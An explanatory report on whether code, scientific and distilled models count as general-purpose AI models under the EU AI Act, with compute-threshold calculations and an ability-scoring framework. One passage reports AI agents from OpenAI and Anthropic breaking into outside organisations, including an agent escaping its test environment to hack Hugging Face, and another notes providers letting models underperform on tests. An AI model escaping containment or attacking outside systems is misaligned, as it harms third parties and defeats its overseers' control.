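# Do specialised, scientific and distilled AI models count as general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act?

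## What is a general-purpose AI model in EU law, and what follows from being one?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI *systems*, which are working products such as a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V concerns *general-purpose AI models*, the trained networks on which companies build many kinds of products. The duties in that chapter fall on the "provider", roughly the company or body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free.

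The large language models behind today's chatbots clearly belong in Chapter V. It is less clear whether the chapter also covers narrower models, such as those that only generate code, only produce speech, or work on protein sequences and no human language, or small models trained on the outputs of a large one. The classification matters for all of these because Chapter V contains the Act's only duty to examine a model itself for abilities that could help cause large-scale harm.

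### The definition, piece by piece

Lawmakers wanted a clear line between models and systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, the definition of a general-purpose AI model should therefore rest on the model's "key functional characteristics", meaning what it can do.

Article 3, point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

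The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data with "self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning to predict missing pieces of the data, such as the next word of a text, without human labels. The Act introduces this as an example, with the words "including where", so a model trained in another way can still qualify.

"Significant generality" is the hardest phrase to interpret. Article 3 defines "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but not "generality", "task" or "competently". *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists generality and a wide range of tasks as separate elements. The Act's wording allows two readings. If generality is a separate requirement, a model could perform many distinct tasks and still not be general, perhaps because all the tasks belong to one field. If generality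 just means performing a wide range of tasks, a model that performs enough tasks within one science would qualify.

The rest of the definition does less to separate one model from another. "Competently" requires some minimum quality, so a model that attempts everything badly should fall outside the definition. "Capable of" refers to the model's ability, not the provider's plans, so a company cannot take a broadly able model out of Chapter V by marketing it for one job. The Act treats systems differently, and the provider's "intended purpose" often decides the outcome for them. Integration into downstream applications is an easy condition to meet. A weather model, for example, can be used in products for shipping, farming and insurance without being general in any ordinary sense.

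The research exception covers a model in the laboratory and ends when the provider places the model on the market. Two other provisions overlap with it, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer specifically builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Release does not obviously end that exclusion, so it could matter a great deal for biology and chemistry models. However, "sole" is a strict requirement, and it is unclear whether a model that drug companies license for commercial work would meet it. Article 3 also defines "putting into service" only for systems, so the phrase is awkward to apply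 to a model that is not part of a system.

### What the recitals add

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves. Two of the AI Act's recitals address generality, and they support somewhat different readings of it.

Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its published questions and answers, treats the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as one indicator of generality among others. Models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, "should be considered to display ...", but a smaller model is not automatically excluded. The recital doesn't limit the kind of data, so taken literally it would cover a billion-parameter model trained only on DNA.

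Large generative models are "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 99*, because they allow flexible generation of content, "such as" text, audio, images or video, which suits a wide range of tasks. Proteins and pressure maps are not on that list, but "such as" leaves the list open, and a typical example does not mark the boundary of a category. Readers will tend to count specialised scientific models as general-purpose if they start from recital 98, but not if they start from recital 99.

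The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rule of thumb that combines training compute with the ability to generate language, images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in its FAQ on them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### Two tiers of duties

The Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Article 53 contains the main duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 contains the main additional duties for those "with systemic risk".

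| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
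| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The open-source relief applies only if the weights and architecture are public, the provider does not monetise the model, and the licence allows free use, modification and distribution.

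The provider of an ordinary model mostly has to do paperwork. It must keep a technical file describing the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. It must also give downstream companies documentation covering matters such as the model's intended tasks and input formats. None of this requires the provider to assess whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid.

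A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the tier even if its training compute is below that threshold.

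A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite reaching the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

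### Why the label matters for hazardous models

A model that does not meet the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) cannot enter the stricter tier by either route, however much computation went into it and however dangerous it is. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, which reproduces the rule in full, both the first sentence and the compute presumption in the second paragraph apply to "a general-purpose AI model". The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

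Suppose one company releases a mid-sized chatbot model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and another releases a model that only designs viral genomes. The chatbot model is general-purpose, so its provider must write the documentation and publish the training summary. Chapter V requires that provider to test for hazards only if the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission classifies it as a model with systemic risk. If the genome model falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, its provider has no duties under Chapter V, even if there is evidence that the model can design a dangerous virus, because the definition depends on a model's breadth rather than its danger.

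A model must be general-purpose for the systemic-risk duties to apply, but that status alone does not trigger them. Classifying a small or specialised model as general-purpose would at first bring only the ordinary duties, though the stricter ones could then follow.

The stricter duties have a fairly definite content. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the systemic-risk tier, and it specifies four systemic risks that every signatory in that tier must assess:

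- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning help with attacks or accidents of those kinds;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

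The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four risks first among large-scale harms and adds threats to fundamental rights. A narrow model could most plausibly pose the biological and cyber risks, since a specialist tool may be good at the relevant skill.

### Dates, and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market from that date, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that these providers need not retrain a model if doing so is technically or economically infeasible, provided they justify this in the documentation.

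In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "digital omnibus on AI". The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. Reports of a "delayed" AI Act refer to this regulation, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The definition in Article 3(63) is unchanged. The two tiers and their duties in Articles 51 to 55 are also unchanged, since the numbered amendments in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) skip from Article 50 to Article 56.

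The change to Article 56 removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a formal legal instrument, and requires it to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The recitals add that the codes have limited legal effect and that following one creates no presumption of conformity.

The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. The exceptions cover regulated products, law enforcement and some other areas. Whether the underlying model is general-purpose can therefore also determine whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the finished product.

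### How enforcement stands

The AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk that technical dialogue with providers is its first choice. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

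The EU AI Office has few staff to supervise general-purpose models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

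The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them from the viewpoint of a firm that represents providers. The Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

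In the best-known cases, the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) relays in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient.

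Lawyers who contest the Act's reach argue that its research exemption covers testing. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, since they apply a provider's duties from the start of pre-training, the first and largest phase of a model's training. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has escaped into another company's network is no longer in a simulated one. It is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as real-world "testing", because Article 3(57) describes such testing as done to gather data and check conformity.

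*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how their safety practices had changed. It also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, call on the EU to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computation they used. The definition has the same weakness, because the duty to notify begins only at the systemic-risk tier. A company that wrongly decides its specialised model is not general-purpose therefore sends the AI Office nothing, and the Office has to discover the model by other means.

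## How does the Commission test a borderline model?

The AI Act gives no way of checking whether a particular model meets its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission provides a rule of thumb in paragraphs 13 to 20 of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines"). The Guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider who ignores them takes a risk.

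### Why compute and output stand in for generality

The European Commission considers it unfeasible to test for generality by comparing a model with a list of tasks, because general-purpose models have so many possible uses. It also wants a simple check, to limit the burden on the many companies that have to work out whether their models count as general-purpose.

The Commission therefore relies on two proxies. One is training compute, the amount of arithmetic done to train the model. Recital 98 refers to a billion parameters and a "large amount" of training data, but doesn't define "large". Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single figure reflects both. Providers can also estimate it before training begins, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. The Commission admits that compute is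 "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and a footnote leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

The other stand-in is modality, here meaning the kind of output a model generates. The Commission gives priority to language. It argues in paragraph 19 that a model trained to generate text or speech can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality confers such a wide range of abilities. This argument has some merit, since a user can describe an entirely new task to a language model in words, and facts about law, cooking and chemistry can all be expressed in language. But it shows only that language tends to make a model general, and the Commission offers no evidence that a model without language must be narrow.

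Models that generate images and video fit the argument less well. The Commission accepts that they usually have a narrower range of abilities and uses. It still includes those that work from text, because they can produce many kinds of visual output, which "can readily accommodate a wide range of distinct tasks", a phrase taken almost word for word from recital 99. The Commission thus treats variety of output as evidence of variety of tasks. The same reasoning could apply to a model that designs many kinds of protein, and the Commission does not explain why it should be limited to images and video.

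### The test in three steps

Paragraph 17 combines the two stand-ins into an "indicative criterion", and paragraph 20 adds an exception clause that can override it. A provider would apply them in this order:

1. Estimate the model's training compute and compare it with 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission expects providers to do this before the start of a large pre-training run.
2. Check what the model can generate. Language counts whether it comes out as text or as audio, and "text" includes computer code. Images and video count if the model makes them from text. A model meets the criterion if its compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate at least one of these outputs.
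3. Ask whether the model's actual abilities contradict that result. A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose if, again exceptionally, it does have that generality and can perform such a range of tasks.

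The third step is decisive because it applies the legal definition itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule".

The Commission's examples suggest that the third step will change the outcome more often than the word "exceptionally" implies. Of the nine models it describes as out of scope, six meet the criterion and are excluded only by the exception clause, including one that can only transcribe speech. The other three are also narrow, but they do not meet the criterion. The only in-scope example is an ordinary language model that easily meets the criterion.

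Under the Guidelines, a model that does not meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose, but none of the ten examples shows such a model. This gap matters for most scientific models, because a model that outputs only protein sequences or pressure maps fails the second step regardless of its compute.

### Counting the operations

For the 10^23 test, the European Commission counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, it counts cumulative compute, which also includes compute used for other purposes, such as generating training data that is not publicly accessible. The Commission's later FAQ describes both thresholds in terms of cumulative compute, which blurs the distinction. The difference hardly matters for a model trained on ordinary text, but it could decide the result for one trained mostly on material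 generated by another model.

Fine-tuning counts towards the total because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as work on the same model. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments and, for a distilled model, the training of the larger model it was distilled from.

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent, as long as they document their assumptions. The annex to the Guidelines explains two methods.

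The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that peak speed they reached on average. The annex applies this to "Model B", an image generator with a billion parameters whose developer reports 200,000 hours of chip time. That is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent, so:

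C = 7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. Since the criterion requires *more* than 10^23, Model B exceeds the threshold before rounding but only equals it afterwards. In its consultation draft, the Commission assumed 56 per cent utilisation for a model with the same figures and arrived at 1.2 × 10^23.

The architecture-based method starts from the model's design. It multiplies the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the common "dense transformer" type, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word), this simplifies to:

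C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. The annex includes these two cases:

- Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Model C, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens: 6 × 0.6 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

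Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C but is below the line, and stays there even if its provider adds the full 30 per cent margin. Model C is above the line because its developer trained it on nearly eleven times as much text. The annex gives eight models in all, without naming them:

| Model | Output | Parameters | Training | Compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
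| A | Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below |
| B | Images | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | 10^23 | On the line |
| C | Language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | Above |
| D | Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 | Above |
| E | Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 | Above |
| F | Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | Above |
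| G | Language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | Above |
| H | Language | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | Above |

Model A has well over a billion parameters, so it would count as general under recital 98 if 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data, but the Commission's criterion excludes it. The recital and the criterion are consistent only if "large" means large by the standards of 2025, and the Commission does describe 10^23 FLOP as typical of models trained on large amounts of data "as of the time of writing". On that reading, the same model could be general-purpose in one year and not in another, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

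Model G's developer had only 61 billion tokens of text and trained the model on them 164 times. Under the formula, this counts the same as training once on ten trillion different tokens, although a model presumably gains less breadth from repetition than from new text. Compute can therefore overstate the generality of a model trained repeatedly on a small specialist collection, and the provider would have to rely on the exception clause to correct this.

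The simplified formula also doesn't suit every model design. When it doesn't, the provider has to count the operations in each pass directly or use the hardware method.

### How 10^22 became 10^23

The Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), a model that could generate text or images was presumed to be general-purpose if it took more than 10^22 FLOP to train, and presumed not to be if it took less. The evidence was four models, two of which had taken only 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

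The final Guidelines dropped those two and added six others, all above 10^23. A footnote explains that academic groups and other non-commercial bodies had trained the smaller models purely for research, so the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover. This is a reasonable view of whom the Act should burden, but it has little to do with generality, since a model's abilities don't depend on whether a university or a company trained it. Model A was also in the draft, at more than seven times the threshold proposed there, but is now excluded because the Commission raised the threshold.

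Even the higher threshold covers many models. When the Guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been.

The final text also no longer mentions a presumption and uses only the term "indicative criterion", according to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A presumption would have put the burden of proof on whoever disputed it. The Act creates a presumption for the systemic-risk tier, where the Commission places the burden on the provider. For the basic definition, paragraphs 13 to 20 do not assign the burden to anyone.

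The Commission also deleted a test that matters more for specialised models. Under the draft, a model that generated neither text nor images could still be general-purpose if its generality and capabilities were "comparable" to those of text and image models above the threshold. This test was vague, but it gave providers of unusual models something to compare them with. The exception clause that replaced it only repeats the words of the definition.

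The figure of 10^23 appears nowhere in the Act, so the Commission can change it by amending the Guidelines. It has promised to review them as soon as experience, technology or court rulings make this necessary, and it may also withdraw them. There is no sign that it has amended or withdrawn them. Its FAQ still gave the same criterion in April 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update from the end of July, gives 10^23 as the current threshold. The update dates the Guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but the Commission's page for them lists no edition from either month, only the version of 18 July 2025.

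If the Commission repeated its 2025 exercise, the threshold would probably rise. Training a model with one billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for Models C and E, would take about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the current threshold.

### What the exception clause leaves open

The test works well for an ordinary chatbot model. The provider can apply it early and with little effort, and hardly anyone would dispute the result. But a borderline model almost always ends up at the third step, where the Guidelines give no measure of generality. They set no minimum number of tasks, no standard for how well a model must perform them, and no criterion for when two tasks are distinct.

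A model that only translates between 200 languages generates text, so it would meet the criterion if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it. Whether it nonetheless falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model depends on how one counts its tasks. Translation is one task, or 39,800 tasks if every pair of languages counts separately in each direction. Most people would probably count it as one, but the Guidelines do not settle the question.

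In most of its examples, the Commission says that a model is not general-purpose if it can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks. The examples don't help much with a borderline model, because its provider needs to know whether its set of tasks is narrow, and they take that as given.

The Court of Justice could also read the definition differently from the Commission. It might give recital 98 more weight and treat a model like Model A as general-purpose, or it might decide that breadth within one science is enough. The Commission itself says that every model needs a case-by-case assessment.

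### Scoring abilities instead

The Commission had also commissioned work on a more direct approach. From September 2024 to June 2025, its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who also gave input on the Guidelines. The Commission published six of their studies in October 2025. One of these, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), proposes measuring a model's generality by testing it. The study represents its authors' views, not the Commission's.

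Burden and colleagues interpret generality as competence in several different kinds of thinking. From a list of 14 abilities, based partly on a psychological theory of human intelligence, they choose four:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression, or understanding and producing ideas in language or another meaningful form;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions;
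- quantitative and logical reasoning.

A procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) scores each ability using more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. For example, a question might need little attention but a lot of logic. The evaluator then gives the questions to the model being tested and, for each ability, calculates how often it succeeds at each level of demand. This calculation excludes questions that demand more of some other ability, so that weak arithmetic does not lower a score for comprehension. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

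Ideally, Burden and colleagues would tie these levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. This becomes impractical for hard questions, because checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people. They therefore suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

The last step is to combine the four scores, either by averaging them or by counting how many exceed a threshold. The study does not fix the threshold, but for its experiments it assumes a value between 3 and 4. These are some of its average scores for 15 language models, which are old by now but show how the method behaves:

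| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | No | No |

Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one at 4.5, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 matches most people's intuitions and say GPT-4o passes at that threshold, although their table lists its score as 3.90. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes at 4.0, but the Llama model with 405 billion fails. Under the Commission's formula, a dense model the size of that Llama model would exceed 10^23 FLOP after training on only about 41 billion tokens of text.

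The two approaches differ even more on small models. The Commission based its threshold on models with about a billion parameters. The Llama model of that size scores 1.61, far below any threshold the study treats as plausible. A threshold of 3 or 4 would therefore exclude models that should count as general under recital 98, and the Commission could hardly adopt it without explaining the conflict. A much lower threshold would fit the recital better but would also include models that do few things well.

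Testing has practical drawbacks too. A provider only learns the result after paying for the training, and one that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to let its model do badly. Questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores. Scores also depend on whether the model is allowed to use tools such as a calculator or web search. In the consultation draft, the Commission called benchmarks "still too immature" to serve as reliable criteria. The study found that scores within a family of models generally rise with compute, which supports using compute as a rough guide to ability, at least for language models.

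A narrow expert model would do badly under this method. Before scoring, the evaluator excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be spoken or given as a few worked examples, but a model that only predicts structures from protein sequences cannot take them in any form. A sequence model that could learn new tasks from examples might pass this step. Someone would then have to devise tests of comprehension and logic as protein sequences, because the method requires tests in the model's own modality.

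An expert model that does understand instructions could still fail because its abilities are uneven. For example, a model that scores 7 for quantitative and logical reasoning and 2 for each of the other three abilities has an ordinary average of 3.25, which would pass at a threshold of 3. It would fail with the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores and gives 2.74, and with the harmonic mean, which penalises them more and gives 2.43. It would also fail under a rule that Burden and colleagues suggest as one option, which requires a model to reach the threshold in at least three of the four abilities. They found that the choice of average made little difference for the language models they tested, but those models had fairly even scores.

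The method makes the exception clause measurable by defining in advance what kind of breadth counts. Breadth means having several general kinds of thinking, and the number of tasks a model can do within one science does not count towards it. A protein model that could do fifty such tasks but couldn't follow instructions would exit the procedure at the same step as a model that could do only one.

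## Do code models and language models retrained for one field count?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count code as text, so a model that writes only Python meets the indicative criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. This rule appears in a footnote, without explanation. The Commission's argument for giving priority to language applies only partly to code, because a programming language is good for exact reasoning but poor for explaining a diagnosis.

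A large code model can then fall outside Chapter V only through the exception clause. None of the Commission's ten examples is a code model, and whether the exception applies probably depends on the kind of code model. Some only fill in missing code, while others follow written instructions about software. Some of the instruction-following models were general language models before a company trained them further on code.

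### A model that only fills in code

Mellum-4b-base is a small model for code completion from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. A programmer's editor sends it the text before and after a gap, and it predicts what belongs in the gap. JetBrains reports 4 billion parameters and about 4.2 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × 4 × 10^9 × 4.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP

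That is about 1 per cent above the threshold. Elsewhere on the same page, JetBrains describes the training data as "over 4 trillion tokens". Exactly 4 trillion would give 9.6 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. The Commission's 30 per cent error margin covers both results.

The hardware-based method gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the other estimate. JetBrains used 256 Nvidia H200 chips for about 20 days, or 4.4 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, for which the Commission uses 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and the Commission usually assumes 50 per cent utilisation. The two methods agree only if the chips ran at about 23 per cent of their peak speed. JetBrains presumably knows the real utilisation, but an outsider can't tell from the published figures whether Mellum meets the criterion.

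It probably doesn't matter much, because there is a good case that the exception clause covers Mellum. One of the Commission's out-of-scope examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to fill in damaged or missing parts of images. Mellum does much the same for source code. It also isn't outstanding at this, correctly restoring 66 per cent of single missing lines and 39 per cent of longer blocks on a standard Python test.

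The definition depends on what a model can do, and Mellum as released completes code. One argument for including it anyway is that a chatbot's underlying model also only continues text until its developer trains it to answer questions, yet everyone treats that model as general. But that model has learnt from text on almost every subject, while Mellum learnt from code collections and English Wikipedia. Another argument is that JetBrains describes Mellum as "fully capable" of further training for specific applications. If the ability to learn new tasks through retraining counted as generality, though, almost every neural network would be general-purpose.

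Little would change for JetBrains if the Commission disagreed. The company released Mellum as open source, so it would only have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content if it meets the conditions for the open-source exemption.

### A code model that follows instructions

JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) describes the company's next model, a mixture of experts, which has 12 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token. The simplified formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so the provider of a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations performed. With 2.5 billion active parameters and 10.65 trillion tokens of pre-training, the estimate is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Later training on long documents and worked examples adds less than 3 per cent, leaving aside a final stage of reinforcement learning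 (training by trial and error) whose size JetBrains doesn't give. Using all 12 billion parameters would give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so Mellum2 exceeds the threshold of 10^23 FLOP either way.

JetBrains' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) covers all six versions of Mellum2 and gives 29 May 2026 as the date they reached the EU market. Article 53 requires such a summary only for general-purpose models, so JetBrains appears to accept that Mellum2 is one. The company may just be cautious, since publishing a summary takes little effort compared with a dispute.

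The summary supports JetBrains' choice. Web pages made up 70 per cent of the data in the first phase of training and code 23 per cent, though code rose to 59 per cent in the third phase. JetBrains also trained Mellum2 on scheduling, function calling and questions in several languages, and suggests using it to summarise documents and direct requests to other models. Mellum2 is a language model with a strong emphasis on software, so the exception clause is unlikely to exclude it.

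A model trained only on code would be harder to classify, but it would be difficult to make one that follows instructions well, because it would have to understand requests that people make in ordinary language, often vaguely. Developers of instruction-following code models therefore have a reason to use broad training data, which makes their models more likely to meet the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

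### Is programming one task or many?

If a provider built a model that followed instructions but was useful only for software, its status as a general-purpose AI model would depend on whether the different jobs in programming count as distinct tasks.

The Commission's examples support treating coding tasks as one activity. The Commission describes "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks, even though a racing game and a strategy game have little in common, and it says the same of "modelling weather patterns or physical systems". If it groups tasks by broad kind of activity, then debugging and testing look like parts of writing software.

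The tasks are more varied than this suggests. JetBrains trained Mellum2 to write new programs, find bugs, generate tests, strengthen security, review code, translate between programming languages and explain code to learners. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar range for the model made by Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool. Its tasks include writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs.

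Cursor also has some evidence that ability in one of these jobs doesn't reliably predict ability in others. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of mostly isolated bug fixes, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model scored 73.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent. Cursor says this near-tie doesn't match their results on tests with a wider mix of tasks. If two models can be about equal at fixing bugs but unequal at other programming work, that is some reason to call the tasks distinct. The evidence is weak, though, because Cursor suspects that test answers leaked into training data and inflated the scores.

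Another argument for counting code models as general-purpose is that software can do many kinds of task. Composer 2 can run commands and search the web, so it can write and run a program to analyse sales figures or simulate a chemical process. A model that solves a problem by writing a program has still solved it. This argument is strong for models that work as agents, running their own code and checking the results. It doesn't apply to a model like Mellum-4b-base, which only suggests the next lines of code.

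Counting tasks is not enough to decide whether these models are general-purpose because, as Burden and colleagues point out in a footnote, the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. Requiring a few tasks that are each a whole field can give the same result as requiring many specific problem types. Their method avoids the count by testing four general abilities.

A capable coding agent would probably do well on that test. In one of Cursor's evaluation tasks, a developer writes a couple of lines complaining that a job was reported as failed even though its later attempts succeeded. The model has to compare the source code with production logs, ignore unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a bug in a separate build tool, which takes comprehension, search and logical reasoning. A model that can do such work competently is hard to describe as narrow, even if all its work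 is in software. The better reading is that instruction-following coding agents are general-purpose models and pure completion models are not, but neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed this.

### A general model retrained for code

Composer 2 raises a further question because Cursor built it on another company's model. The base was Kimi K2.5, a general language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released with open weights. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued its pre-training on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming jobs. Cursor describes the result as "specializing entirely on coding ability".

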